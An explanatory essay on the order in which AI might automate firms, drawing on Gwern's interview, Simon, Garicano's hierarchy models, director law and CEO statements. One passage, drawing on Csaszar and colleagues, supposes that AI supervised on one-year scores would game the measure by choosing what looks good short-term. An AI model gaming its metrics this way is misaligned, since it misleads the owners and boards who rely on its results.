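# The order in which AI would automate firms, and whether human-led firms would keep an edge

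## What does it mean to automate a firm from the bottom up or from the top down?

A firm is usually a hierarchy. Most of its people do the work, a smaller number coordinate them, and a few at the top decide what the firm makes and where its money goes. If AI can do most of this work, it could replace people from either end. In bottom-up automation, AI takes over routine roles first and executive roles last. In top-down automation, AI takes over management and executive decisions while people still do much of the work below. The order affects who keeps a job, for how long, and who runs the firm in the meantime. It also raises the question of whether a firm that kept a person at the top would do better or worse than one that automated that job too.

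In August 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous researcher and writer who saw early how far language models would improve with scale. Patel asked whether AI would automate companies "top-down (starting with the CEO) or bottom-up (starting with all the workers)". He published the transcript, *Gwern*, that November.

Branwen answered that all the pressures favor automating firms from the bottom up. He said it is "much more palatable in every way" to start with the lowest jobs and work upward, until human executives oversee a firm of AIs. If people are better than AI at anything, he argued, it should be long-term vision. He expected AI to be too myopic to carry out a novel long-term strategy, an argument he based on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward. One human "Steve Jobs-type" would therefore sit at the top of a pyramid of AIs and approve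 or reject their proposals. Branwen concluded that such firms should outcompete entirely AI ones, though he allowed that the human's contribution "may be hard to quantify".

In Patel's transcript, the all-AI firms keep making "myopic choices", while in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, the copy on Branwen's own site, they keep making "myopic 'justifiable' choices". The longer version is more informative because it describes firms that go wrong through a series of decisions that each look defensible on the evidence available that day.

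### Four claims in one answer

Branwen's answer runs together four claims that call for different evidence:

- The pressures on firms favour starting at the bottom. Employment data and the record of what firms have actually automated bear on this.
- AI will be too myopic for novel long-term strategy, where myopia means a tendency to prefer choices that pay or can be justified soon over choices that pay more later. This is a claim about how AI systems learn and behave.
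- A person with taste can pick out the good proposals from those the AIs bring. Taste here is the ability to choose the best of several proposals when no agreed measure ranks them.
- Firms led this way will outcompete fully automated ones. This is a claim about markets.

The claim about pressures could be true even if people have no advantage, since executives might keep their posts for years just because replacing them is awkward. AI could also be myopic in the way Branwen expects, and impatient owners might still put it in charge.

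The answer also shifts between taste and vision, which are easy to confuse. Vision is a judgement about what the firm should become, made before the evidence for it is in. A chief executive with taste but no vision depends on the proposals that come in. If the AIs are as myopic as Branwen supposes, those proposals will probably not include a bold ten-year plan, so the chief executive has to supply some direction, or at least reshape the proposals.

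Branwen seems to have had something like this in mind. When Patel asked him what his last task would be before AI took that over too, Branwen said he would choose among the essays his AI "minions" brought him, and perhaps send one back with an idea for developing it further, which is an editor's job and involves more than a veto.

The claim about competition requires the most to be true. The human edge has to exist and outweigh the disadvantage of routing decisions through one slow person who, in Branwen's picture, looks at "every individual thing". It also has to improve the firm's results before the firm runs out of money.

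### The layers of a firm and what each decides

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon defined an organization as a pattern of communications and relations among people, including "the processes for making and implementing decisions" (quoted in *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, 2019). On this view, a description of a firm is largely an account of who decides what.

At a manufacturer considering a second factory, the owners supply the capital, elect the directors and can sell their shares if they dislike the plan. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves or refuses the largest commitments, including this one. The executives decide whether to propose a factory, for which product, and what the firm will give up to pay for it. Middle managers turn the approved plan into budgets, schedules and staffing, and report back when it does not fit the facts. Production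 workers, who here include clerks, programmers and sales staff as well as machine operators, make many small decisions about how to do each job.

Klahr and Leavitt, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, an essay from about 1966, described how problems become better defined as they pass down these layers. New tasks enter at the top in vague form. People there define them and pass them down, and the layers below define them further. By the time a task is routine, the people at the top have moved on to the next vague problem. The essay's examples range from payroll, where every step is fixed, through production scheduling, where the output is a plan and the roles are looser, to a decision to expand plant capacity, for which no procedure exists. A computer program could replace the payroll staff almost one for one, because the firm had already organized those people much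 like a program.

Precisely defined tasks are concentrated at the bottom of a firm, which is a reason to automate from the bottom up. But Klahr and Leavitt also thought that the tops of large companies would be similar and fairly interchangeable, because top executives everywhere deal with novel and ill-defined problems. They expected the lower parts to be specific to each company's work. If they were right, an AI system that learned to run one company well might be able to run many, so the reward for automating the top would be large.

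### Tasks, roles and decision rights

"AI has automated management" can mean that AI has taken over a task, a role, or a decision right. A task is one piece of work, such as forecasting next quarter's demand. A role is the set of tasks and responsibilities that a firm assigns to one person. A decision right is the authority to make a decision that other people then act on. Delegation means giving AI that authority, which is separate from whether AI can decide well.

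The number of roles in a firm does not fall in simple proportion to the number of tasks automated. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes a historical example from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of information technology at work. Firms once took the parts of executive work that they could write down and systematize and turned them into jobs for middle managers. The executives stayed, and their standing rose because everyone now saw them as holding the skill that remained.

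The same could happen with AI, with software in place of the new middle managers. An executive who hands forecasting, analysis and drafting to AI keeps the job but no longer does most of its tasks. That is top-down automation if we count tasks, even though the number of jobs at the top hasn't changed. Much of the apparent disagreement about the order of automation comes from whether people count tasks or jobs.

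Decision rights can also move separately from jobs. A retailer that lets software set prices without anyone's approval has delegated a decision, perhaps without laying anyone off. Conversely, a chief executive might sign whatever the AI recommends. The executive still formally holds the right to decide, but that right means little if they have neither the time nor the knowledge to refuse.

The distinction between ability and delegation is old. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a RAND Corporation paper, said that as the programming problems were solved, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on "the economic and other consequences of the change".

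### Three arrangements

In an ordinary firm, people both do the work and direct it. Replacing people with AI in one or both roles gives three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who makes the executive decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human-led AI firm | AI | A person |
| Fully automated firm | AI | AI |
| Firm with an AI manager | Mostly people | AI |

Bottom-up automation produces the human-led AI firm, Branwen's pyramid, if it stops one step short of the end. Top-down automation that is only partly complete produces a firm with an AI manager and human workers. Either route leads to the fully automated firm if nothing stops it. Such a firm is defined by AI making the executive decisions, so it may still have human shareholders and even a human board.

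Branwen compared only the two kinds of firm in which AI does the work. He left out firms in which an AI manages human staff. These could matter a good deal for some years in trades such as building or catering, where the physical work is hard to automate but much of the management consists of handling information. Real firms will also mix these arrangements. A company might let AI run purchasing on its own, leave a person in charge of new products, and keep employing people in the warehouse.

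### Earlier forecasts

The idea of putting a machine at the top of a firm is older than the business computer. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) retells a story from Andrew Hodges's 1983 biography of Alan Turing. Over lunch at Bell Labs in 1943, Turing and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, discussed the kind of machine intelligence they hoped to build. Turing said he wasn't interested in a powerful brain, only a "mediocre brain" like that of the head of AT&T, the telephone company that owned the laboratory. The machine would take in facts about commodity prices and stocks and then answer whether to buy or sell.

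Csaszar and colleagues read Turing's example as a description of an AI chief executive and compare it with a recent remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that an AI will someday "clearly" do his job much better than he does. But the example covers only buying or selling a commodity, which is a single task, and market prices soon show whether the answer was right. A company president also has to decide which questions to ask. Turing was joking at the expense of company presidents, not forecasting which jobs would go first.

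In "Management in the 1980's", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler expected computers and management science to reduce the number of middle managers and change what top executives did. Their forecast doesn't fit neatly into either bottom-up or top-down automation, because the heaviest job losses are in the middle of the hierarchy, while top executives remain but do different work.

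Leavitt checked the forecast himself about eight years later. Klahr and Leavitt found that computers had by then affected many routine jobs at the lower levels and had hardly touched top managers. The effect on the middle was unclear, though middle line managers had certainly "not been swept away". The sequence they described is much closer to bottom-up automation. Computers were first used to do fast arithmetic for known routine work, and from about 1955 they were also used for inventory control and production scheduling. Information systems were just beginning to affect somewhat higher levels. Next came heuristic programs, which made problems manageable by making good but fallible guesses, and which might eventually affect upper management as earlier programs had affected the lower levels.

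A forecast can be right about which tasks computers will take over but wrong about which roles will disappear. In *Slimming Management's Midriff*, Peter Drucker recalled a widely quoted *Harvard Business Review* article that had pronounced middle managers obsolete thirty years before (probably Leavitt and Whisler's, though he gave it another title). In many companies, he wrote, the layer between the first-line supervisor and the top had since grown three or four times faster than sales. Nearly all of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, later claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, and many people attributed this to information technology. But *Middle Management Downsizing*, a study of that explanation, noted that earlier research had found technology increasing the number of middle managers, and that thirty years of work had produced inconsistent findings.

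Simon addressed this question in his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which Langlois quotes at length. He predicted that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically capable of replacing people in "any and all human functions in organizations". He said this capability would not determine how firms used machines. Firms would divide the work by comparative advantage, giving machines the tasks where their lead over people was largest, even if machines were better at everything.

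In Simon's example, computers take over the work usually ranked higher. Suppose computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employee grievances, with equal quality in both. Simon expected the computers to make the investment decisions and the executives to handle the grievances.

Whether the firm splits the work as Simon described depends on the price of machine time relative to the executive's. If an hour of machine time costs *r* and an hour of the executive's time costs *w*, the machine does one executive-hour of investment work for *r*/100 and one executive-hour of grievance work for *r*/10. The split holds when *w* is between those two figures, which means an hour of machine time costs between ten and a hundred times as much as an hour of the executive's. If machine time becomes cheaper than that, the machine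 takes the grievances as well, unless the executive accepts lower pay. The example was a natural one in 1960, when computer time was scarce and expensive, but its logic protects workers much less once machine time is cheap.

Simon therefore expected the order of automation to depend on the type of task. He thought that machines would match the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, but that matching "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" would take much longer. A machine could take over an investment decision at the top of the firm well before a repair job at the bottom, so the order he expected is partly top-down. But he did not expect executives to disappear. The workers in his future corporation include people doing small manual jobs not worth automating, maintenance workers, bosses who handle non-routine matters, designers, and people in personal service. He counted the highest managers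 among the designers because they design organizations.

Langlois judged in 2002 that these predictions had held up remarkably well. He argued that they would continue to hold because it would still make economic sense to build machines that are "idiots-savants", excellent at well-structured work and useless outside it, so people would increasingly move into tasks that require judgement amid ambiguity and surprise. General-purpose language models have weakened that premise. A single model can now both draft a reply to a grievance and analyse an investment. The more similar its advantage over people is in the two tasks, the less useful comparative advantage is for predicting which one a firm will hand over first.

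## Why would automation start with routine roles and move upward?

If comparative advantage gives little guidance, the order of automation will depend more on who decides, how much harm mistakes do and what the firm can check. Branwen said that "all of the pressures" favour starting at the bottom, but besides AI's supposed myopia he named only one, that starting there is more palatable. There are other pressures too. Executives choose what to automate, and they seldom choose their own jobs. Routine work produces quick results and plenty of examples to learn from, and a single mistake in it does little harm. The law also reserves some senior posts for people.

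Some of these pressures will probably last longer than others. Executives can keep protecting their own jobs long after AI could do them better, but the risk of costly mistakes becomes a reason to automate an executive's job as soon as AI makes fewer such mistakes than the executive does.

### Who chooses what to automate

Executives decide which projects get funded, including automation projects. A chief executive looking for savings will notice a support department of 400 people long before executive jobs, and has no personal reason to consider automating those. Managers also have a reason to start with other people's departments, because they get credit for the savings without losing their own jobs.

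Techdirt's *CEOs Who Think AI Replaces Their Employees Are Just Bad CEOs* (2026) describes four examples, forwarded to its writer over three months, of chief executives promoting language models to their whole staff by email. These are anecdotes from annoyed employees, but they show that such instructions usually come from the top.

According to TechRadar's *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic*, developers who had reportedly lost their jobs in an employer's "AI Transformation" tried to automate the top of a firm instead. They built OpenExecutive, an open-source system meant to do the work of a chief executive and the rest of the top team. *New AI Designed to Replace CEOs* (Landymore, 2026) also covers the system. Only a board, however, could give the software a chief executive's authority.

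Habit, as well as self-interest, would delay automation at the top. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the interviewer asked why OpenAI had not built an internal tool that Altman thought was within reach. Altman replied that "people get stuck in their own ways of doing things". This happens at every level of a firm, but an executive can order a clerk to change, while only the board can order the chief executive to.

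The weak point in this argument is that owners elect the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. Scattered shareholders may find this hard to organize, but a majority owner could do it quickly. A new company also has no incumbents to protect, so its founder could use AI as finance chief from the start without dismissing anyone. Executive self-interest therefore explains a delay at established firms better than it explains a permanent order, and it has no bearing on whether people do these jobs well.

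Starting at the bottom is clearly more "palatable", to use Branwen's word, to the people who make the decision, but whether it is more palatable to everyone else depends on how strongly customers and staff want a person in charge. Sandle (2026), in *Who should lead in the age of AI?*, reported that Canadians were cautious about AI executives, and argued that replacing human executives entirely could do more harm to a firm's reputation than the change was worth. But dismissing two thousand clerks also damages a firm's reputation, and the public would probably have little sympathy for a very highly paid executive who lost a job to software.

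### What a mistake costs

An invented example shows why a firm might start with routine decisions even if nobody were protecting a job. When a firm hands a decision to AI, it saves the labour that a person would have spent on it. Against that it has to set the cost of checking the AI's work and the cost of any additional mistakes:

*gain per decision = labour saved − checking cost − (added error rate × loss per error)*

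The added error rate is the AI's error rate minus the person's, so it is negative when the AI makes fewer mistakes. The table applies the formula to a customer-support ticket and to a decision about entering a new market. It leaves out the cost of checking the market-entry decision.

| | Support ticket | Market entry, AI errs more | Market entry, AI errs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour saved | $5 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
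| Checking cost | $0.50 | not counted | not counted |
| Added error rate | +2 points | +2 points | −2 points |
| Loss per error | $50 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Gain per decision | $3.50 | −$980,000 | +$1,020,000 |

On the ticket, the firm saves $5, pays 50 cents for checking and loses an average of $1 to additional errors. It would still break even if the AI's error rate were 9 points higher than the clerk's. On market entry, the firm saves $20,000 of executive time, but 2 more points of error cost it $1 million on average. It loses money if the AI's error rate is more than 0.04 points higher than the executive's. A mediocre AI is therefore good enough for tickets but not for market entry, so while AI is mediocre, firms that do this arithmetic will automate from the bottom up.

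The result reverses if the AI's error rate is 2 percentage points lower than the executive's. Automating one market-entry decision then gains as much as automating about 291,000 tickets, and the top of the firm becomes the most valuable place to automate.

The same numbers weaken the case for removing the executive, though, because almost everything at the top depends on accuracy rather than on the labour costs that drive automation at the bottom. If 2 points of accuracy are worth $1 million, the firm shouldn't care much about saving $20,000 of executive time. It could pay for both the executive and the AI if the two together make fewer mistakes than either alone.

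Losses can be smaller or larger than those in the table. A firm could begin with a trial in one city that can lose no more than $500,000. Two added percentage points of error would then cost $10,000 on average, and the firm would come out $10,000 ahead by delegating the decision. Small errors can also add up, because every copy of a system may make the same mistake on the same day, which human clerks rarely do. Suppose an update causes the software to mishandle a refund rule, and it gets 20,000 tickets wrong before anyone notices. At $50 each, that is a $1 million loss from work that looked safe to automate because one error costs little.

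### How a firm would know whether AI is better

The example depends on a difference of 2 percentage points, which a firm can measure for tickets but almost never for market entry. Suppose people get 10 percent of decisions wrong and the AI gets 12 percent wrong. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), the firm would need about 3,800 decisions from each to tell them apart. A support desk that handles 1,000 tickets a day and gives half to the AI would have enough in eight days, while a firm that enters two markets a year would need nearly 4,000 years.

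Each market entry also takes years to succeed or fail, and nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. Support tickets also leave a long record of questions and answers that developers can use to train AI.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of levels from self-driving cars to business strategy. The car industry's scale combines what a car can do with how much of the driving a person hands over to it. The essay separates the two, using a causal ladder that ranks tasks by the kind of reasoning they demand and a delegation ladder that ranks how much authority the firm gives to AI.

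The computer scientist Judea Pearl described a causal ladder with three rungs: noticing associations, predicting the effects of an action, and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Csaszar and colleagues added a fourth rung, which is building an entirely new model of how a business could work.

| Reasoning | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen if this continues? | Adjusting stock or hiring to forecast demand |
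| Interventional | What happens if we do this familiar thing? | Finding out which customers buy only because of a coupon |
| Extrapolative | What would happen if we did something new to us? | Apple extending its own chip design from phones to laptops |
| Model-building | What would make a wanted future possible? | Sam Walton's Walmart or Steve Jobs's Macintosh |

The coupon example shows how the first two kinds of reasoning differ. A delivery company may notice that people with coupons buy more and conclude that it should send more coupons. But many of those people would have bought anyway, so the company has to estimate who buys because of the coupon. Model-building is the closest of the four to what Branwen calls vision. The data to test a new model mostly do not exist until someone pays to launch it.

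The delegation ladder follows the career of a human strategist:

- As an analyst, AI gathers and summarizes information and people make every decision. Csaszar and colleagues consider this use already widespread.
- As an associate, it proposes options within a frame that people have set.
- As a unit manager, it makes recurring decisions, such as changing prices or moving resources between projects, within fixed budgets and rules.
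- As a chief executive, it proposes or carries out major moves such as mergers.

In this framework, how far a firm delegates decisions to AI depends on whether it can score them credibly and often, contain or reverse a bad one, state what a good result is, and hold someone responsible. The difficulty of the reasoning is not a criterion, so a task on any rung of the causal ladder could in principle be delegated at any level. The essay therefore concludes that AI will enter strategy "where its performance is most measurable".

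Csaszar and colleagues' main analogy is algorithmic trading. Once traders had an accepted measure showing that machines did better, competition quickly pushed them to hand decisions to the machines, and nobody required the machines to reason like traders. Systems sometimes perform well without a theory that a person would recognize. To illustrate this, Csaszar and colleagues repeat a joke attributed to Fred Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech recognition laboratory, that the recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist.

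How easily work can be scored explains the order of automation better than rank does. Work at the bottom of a firm is usually easier to score, so firms will mostly automate from the bottom up, but there are exceptions. Although top executives decide whether to buy another company, that decision can be scored quickly because share prices respond to the announcement at once. In a study by Kumar and colleagues that the essay summarizes, machine-learning models trained on past acquisitions could outperform human decision makers at predicting that response. Some low-ranked work is also hard to score, such as a receptionist calming a frightened patient.

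The framework is a conceptual argument that no one has yet tested against what firms have delegated. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that the trading analogy is loose, because strategy has slower feedback, vaguer goals and causes that are harder to untangle. They leave open whether AI will gain authority by learning to reason causally or by doing well on measurable tasks without causal reasoning.

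They also warn that people and systems learn to game any measure that becomes a target, which has a consequence the essay does not develop. If a board delegates only what it can score within a year, the AI will make choices that look good within a year, even if it can plan for ten. Branwen expected AI to be short-sighted because of how developers train it, but how boards supervise it could produce the same behaviour.

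Firms can also change what they can measure. Csaszar and colleagues call for simulations, audits and benchmarks that would give evidence of a decision's quality years before its results arrive. If researchers build good ones, firms could delegate more senior decisions to AI without any improvement in the AI itself.

### What the law requires of directors and officers

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every board member to be "a natural person", meaning a human rather than a company or software. California and Nevada have the same requirement, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, a post on a California corporate law site.

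The Delaware statute has no such wording for officers, including the chief executive. It leaves their titles and duties to the company's bylaws or the board. A lawyer could still argue that an officer has to be a person of some kind, since the statute allows "the same person" to hold several offices and AI is not a legal person. The company can avoid that argument by giving a human the title and having AI do the work. Directors do not have to run the firm themselves, because Delaware requires only that a corporation's business be managed "by or under the direction of" its board.

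One provision of Delaware law does give directors a reason to keep people between themselves and AI. It protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen outside experts. The statute describes those experts as persons, which AI isn't. A director who acts directly on an AI's recommendation may therefore have less protection than one who acts on a human officer's report, even if the officer got everything in it from the same AI.

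Britain's *Companies Act 2006* is less strict, requiring at least one director to be a natural person. If a company has none, the government can order it to appoint one within one to three months, and ignoring the order is a criminal offence. Other companies can fill the remaining seats, so a company that follows an AI's decisions could in principle hold one, although it would need a human director of its own.

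Parliament has also passed a stricter rule that would require all directors to be natural persons, with exceptions that ministers could specify. The law firm Gateley noted, in a briefing on reforms due in March 2024, that the government had not yet brought this rule into force. The version of the Act current to 17 August 2026 includes it only "for specified purposes", so the general requirement still does not apply.

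Some American legislators want to keep AI out of roles below the board too. House Bill 469 in the Ohio Legislature would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role", and would void any such appointment. A 2026 bill in the Missouri House has nearly identical wording. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) covers a Missouri Senate hearing on a similar bill, which would also prevent AI from owning property.

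None of these had become law by September. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted related bills in 12 states since 2022 and four enacted laws, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. These laws deny AI legal personhood but do not settle whether a non-person can run a corporation. In November, Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported that Ohio legislators would probably miss their December deadline.

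The sponsors are motivated more by religion and corporate liability than by saving executives' jobs. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes religious motives in Ohio and quotes the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill, which passed that state's House by 94 votes to 2, as wanting to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". That aim requires a person whom a court can hold responsible, but that person need not have made the decision.

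The law therefore protects formal control, the legal right to decide, much better than effective control, which belongs to whoever's judgement settles the matter. A human director who approves every AI recommendation unread satisfies the natural-person rule. British law can hold a "shadow director" liable, meaning someone whose instructions a board habitually follows without having appointed them. An AI that the board obeys would probably not count as a shadow director, but a person who controlled the AI might.

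Liability still gives directors a reason to read an AI's recommendation and keep the ability to refuse it, because they could face a lawsuit or a fine. But if AI became reliably better than the directors, the same risk would make a cautious director afraid to overrule it. Some lawyers also want to remove the formal requirement that directors be human. In a note in the *Hastings Law Journal*, Daeenabi argued that American corporations should have the option of appointing AI directors alongside human ones.

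### Reasons to start at the top

The most popular argument for top-down automation is about pay. Dunn (2023) argued in *CEOs are hugely expensive. Why not automate them?* that a role as expensive as thousands of workers is the obvious one to automate. The heads of listed American companies earn about 300 times as much as an ordinary worker, according to a figure cited in Huxiu's *21世纪CEO会否被AI取代？* (2026), a Chinese business commentary.

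That is a lot for one job but little compared with a large firm's payroll. In a firm with 10,000 workers, a chief executive paid at that ratio costs 3 percent as much as the workforce, so the firm would save more by automating one routine job in thirty. The cost of a support system is also spread across hundreds of jobs, whereas an AI chief executive fills only one. The argument for replacing chief executives because of their pay is stronger if a vendor can sell the same system to thousands of firms, which is plausible if Klahr and Leavitt were right that the tops of large companies resemble one another. Even then, the break-even example suggests that the quality of a chief executive's decisions matters far more than the salary.

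A better argument starts from the tasks in each job. The head of a hotel chain reads reports, writes messages, talks to people and makes decisions. A housekeeper in one of the hotels moves through cluttered rooms and handles wet towels, loose cables and guests' belongings. A language model can already take in and produce most of the information the chief executive handles, but it can't do physical tasks such as stripping a bed.

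This is an instance of Moravec's paradox, which Csaszar and colleagues cite. Skills that people find basic can be very hard for computers, but computers can sometimes do work that people regard as advanced if they have more computing power. Simon had expected the same gap. It suggests that automation would happen in the reverse of Branwen's order.

According to Huxiu, Kai-Fu Lee, chief executive of the Chinese company 01.AI, has built a "Kai-Fu AI" that summarizes meetings he did not attend and a "commitment ledger" that tracks whether managers have done what they promised. Following up on promises is a large part of supervision, and the software does this for Lee. He remains in charge, so AI has taken over tasks rather than a role.

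An executive's job also includes work that doesn't appear in any document, such as persuading a nervous investor to wait another year or ending a feud between two department heads. AI may become good at finding the right words, but the investor and the department heads may still find them unpalatable coming from a machine.

### What chief executives have said about being replaced

Altman has predicted that AI would someday do his job better. In a November 2025 interview reported by eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2025), he went further and said he would be ashamed if OpenAI did not become the first large company with an AI chief executive. According to Storyboard18, a business news site, he thought this could happen within "single-digit years" and that AI would run an entire department at OpenAI before then. That route starts in the middle of the hierarchy, with AI as a unit manager on the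 delegation ladder. A firm can cap a unit manager's budget and check its results before making it chief executive.

Eight months later, Altman said that people do not want an AI boss, according to The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*. He had changed his mind about the demand for one, but he did not withdraw the claim that AI could do the job. His objection was about how people would feel, which fits Branwen's point about what is palatable better than the idea that executives have a skill AI lacks.

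Other technology leaders disagree about whether AI could lead companies. Huxiu reports that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, called the chief executive's job perhaps one of the easiest for AI to do. Satya Nadella of Microsoft thought it far-fetched that AI would run companies entirely, and said people would always need to lead.

These statements are weak evidence about timing. All three men run companies that sell AI, so saying that it could do even their own jobs is good advertising, and none of them has handed over the job. The remarks count against a simple version of the self-interest argument, that executives never consider their own replacement. But a chief executive can discuss an AI successor in public for years without asking the board to appoint one.

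### A third order, with management automated under a human board

*Looking back from 2041*, a scenario posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title "A brief history of the automated corporation", imagines AI replacing workers in the middle of the firm while people remain above and below them. Automation therefore need not move in order from one end of the firm to the other. The scenario is presented as one possible future, not a prediction.

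Automation starts at the bottom of the firm and moves up. In the later 2020s, workers consult AI about everyday tasks, and companies collect detailed data on what they want from each task. Managers then reorganize the work into forms that AI handles well. By the early to mid 2030s, specialized AI systems also advise on which parts of a workflow to automate next. People supervise the automated processes at first and correct errors, but before long AI can do most of the supervision too, or it is no longer needed.

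The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032. They are mostly gimmicks that do not perform very well, and their human boards do something close to management. Fully automated management spreads quickly over the next few years. Many companies end up with a human board, human employees for the tasks that suit people, and almost no human managers. Cheap general-purpose robots do not take over most of the remaining physical work until the late 2030s.

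In this story, managers lose their jobs because there is less for them to do, not because AI turns out to be a better leader. Much of their work was coordinating and checking people, and less of that is needed once software does the work below them. The records the firm gathered while automating the routine tasks also make it easier to score how well those tasks are managed. Physical work protects some of the people at the bottom and the law protects the board, but middle managers have neither protection.

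The pressures that favour people at the top also weaken in the scenario. Firms whose leaders are slow to adopt AI lose on price, and many go out of business in the mid and late 2030s, so executives cannot protect their jobs for long by refusing to automate them. After a series of scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make AI service providers liable when their services help a company break the law. Courts can then hold a provider responsible, not just a human executive. Many countries still require human directors, but those directors increasingly leave much or all of their work to AI.

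A reader who commented on the post objected that management is many different tasks, which AI will not master all at once. Scheduling a project and setting a company's strategy differ greatly in the training data available and in how good an AI has to be before anyone will use it. The same reader pointed out that small companies that can't afford a project manager might gladly use an automated one that was worse than a professional. Their alternative is an owner who does the planning in their spare time, which is much easier to match than the work of the experienced executive in the market-entry example. Automated management could therefore spread first among small firms that never had many managers to replace.

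Another commenter argued that if AI speeds up its own development, automated management under a human board could become outdated almost as soon as it caught on. AI might soon be able to do the board's work as well.

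## What do economic models of hierarchy predict?

How easily a firm can score a task affects when it will hand that task to AI, but doesn't determine how many managers the firm will still need once AI does the work below them. The standard economic model for that question comes from *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano 2000), which treats a hierarchy as a way of getting hard problems to the few people who can solve them without wasting their time on easy ones.

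In the model, workers take problems as they come. They learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a manager, who knows everything the workers know and can also solve rarer problems. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

In this model, firms have layers because stuck workers can't tell who knows the answer. If workers could easily tell what kind of problem they had, they would take it straight to the right specialist and the firm would need no hierarchy. AI that was good at sending problems to the right specialist could therefore remove layers without solving any more problems itself.

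### How many workers one manager can support

In 2004, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, set out a simple version with two layers. Each worker handles one problem per period. A manager has one period of time to give, and each question takes up a fraction *h* of it, whether or not the manager knows the answer. If *n* workers each pass up a given share of their problems, the manager's time runs out when *h* × *n* × (share passed up) = 1. Rearranging gives the span of control, the number of workers one manager can support:

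*span of control = 1 / (h × share of problems passed up)*

Suppose *h* is 0.25, so a manager can take four questions per period. If workers solve 80 percent of their problems, each sends 0.2 questions per period to a manager, and one manager can support 20 workers. If workers solve 90 percent, one manager can support 40. A firm with 2,000 workers would then need 50 managers instead of 100.

The remaining managers are as busy as before, but the problems they get are harder. Suppose a manager can solve 95 percent of the firm's problems. When workers solve 80 of every 100 problems, the manager gets the other 20 and solves 15 of them. When workers solve 90, the manager gets 10 and solves 5. The manager's success rate falls from 75 to 50 percent, although the manager knows as much as before.

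Halving *h* would also double the span, but it would change the firm differently. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) found that easier communication makes workers rely more on their managers, so the firm solves more of its problems near the top. When knowledge is easier to acquire, every layer solves more for itself. AI could have either effect. A tool that condenses a long case file for a manager lowers *h*, while a tool that answers the worker's question reduces the number of cases that reach the manager.

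### A firm with several layers

The 2005 paper also covers firms with more layers of managers, in which managers pass up the problems they can't solve. The number of managers in a layer equals the number of workers times *h* times the share of problems the layer below can't solve. The table applies this to an invented firm with 2,000 workers, where first-line managers can solve 95 percent of all problems and senior managers 99.8 percent.

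| Problems that workers solve | First-line managers | Senior managers | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 25 | 1 |
| 90% | 50 | 25 | 1 |
| 95% | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 99.8% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If AI agents replace the workers and then improve, the firm loses its lowest layer of management first. The number of senior managers starts to fall only once the agents can solve more than 95 percent of problems. At 97 percent, the firm needs 15 senior managers instead of 25. The chief executive takes four questions per period in every row of the table. This is bottom-up automation, and the last row is Branwen's pyramid. The chief executive only needs to be able to solve some problems that nobody below can.

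The table assumes a fixed amount of work, but cheap AI labour would probably increase it. If the agents in the last row took on 20,000 problems instead of 2,000, they would send up 40 questions per period, ten times what one person can handle. The firm would then need more people at the top, or agents that failed a tenth as often.

### Adding AI agents to the model

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this framework. People in the model differ in knowledge, the share of problems they can solve alone. They can work by themselves or in two-layer firms, as workers or as "solvers", who act as managers. Computing power, or compute, runs AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge, which is below 100 percent. Each agent is a perfect substitute for a person with the same knowledge.

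In the model, compute is so plentiful compared with human time that there are more agents than people can work with. Some agents therefore work alone, and the rent for an agent equals what it could produce alone.

In the model, a two-layer firm can use AI in two ways. A "bottom-automated" firm has AI workers and a human solver, which makes it a small version of the human-led AI firm. A "top-automated" firm has human workers and an AI solver. No firm uses AI in both layers, because the model assumes that all AI agents know the same things, so an AI solver would get stuck on the same problems as the AI workers. The absence of fully automated hierarchies therefore follows from this assumption, not from any finding about human skill. A real firm could have a cheap AI model do the work and a stronger one handle the exceptions.

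Ide and Talamàs distinguish AI in two ways:

- Autonomous AI can do production work as well as give advice. Non-autonomous AI can only advise.
- Basic AI knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived. Advanced AI knows as much as someone who was a solver.

Basic, autonomous AI provides cheap workers. Firms then want more solvers, so some of the more knowledgeable human workers become solvers. The best solvers go to firms with AI workers. The people who remain workers rely on less knowledgeable solvers than before and produce less.

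When AI is autonomous and advanced, it also provides cheap solvers. The least knowledgeable human solvers move into routine work, and the least knowledgeable workers get their help from AI. But the most knowledgeable people still solve problems for AI workers.

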